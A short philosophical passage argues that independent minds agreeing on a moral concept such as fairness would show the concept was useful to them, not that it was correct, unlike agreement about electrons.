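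If other minds independently arrived at the concept of an electron, the best explanation would be that electrons exist. Agreement about a moral concept would be harder to interpret. Minds that needed to cooperate might all develop a concept of fairness because those without one did badly, just as separate lineages evolved the shape of a crab because it suited their circumstances. That would show that the concept was useful to them, but not that it was correct. Minds that competed for territory might just as regularly develop a concept of an outsider whose suffering doesn't count, and their agreement would be no reason to adopt it.
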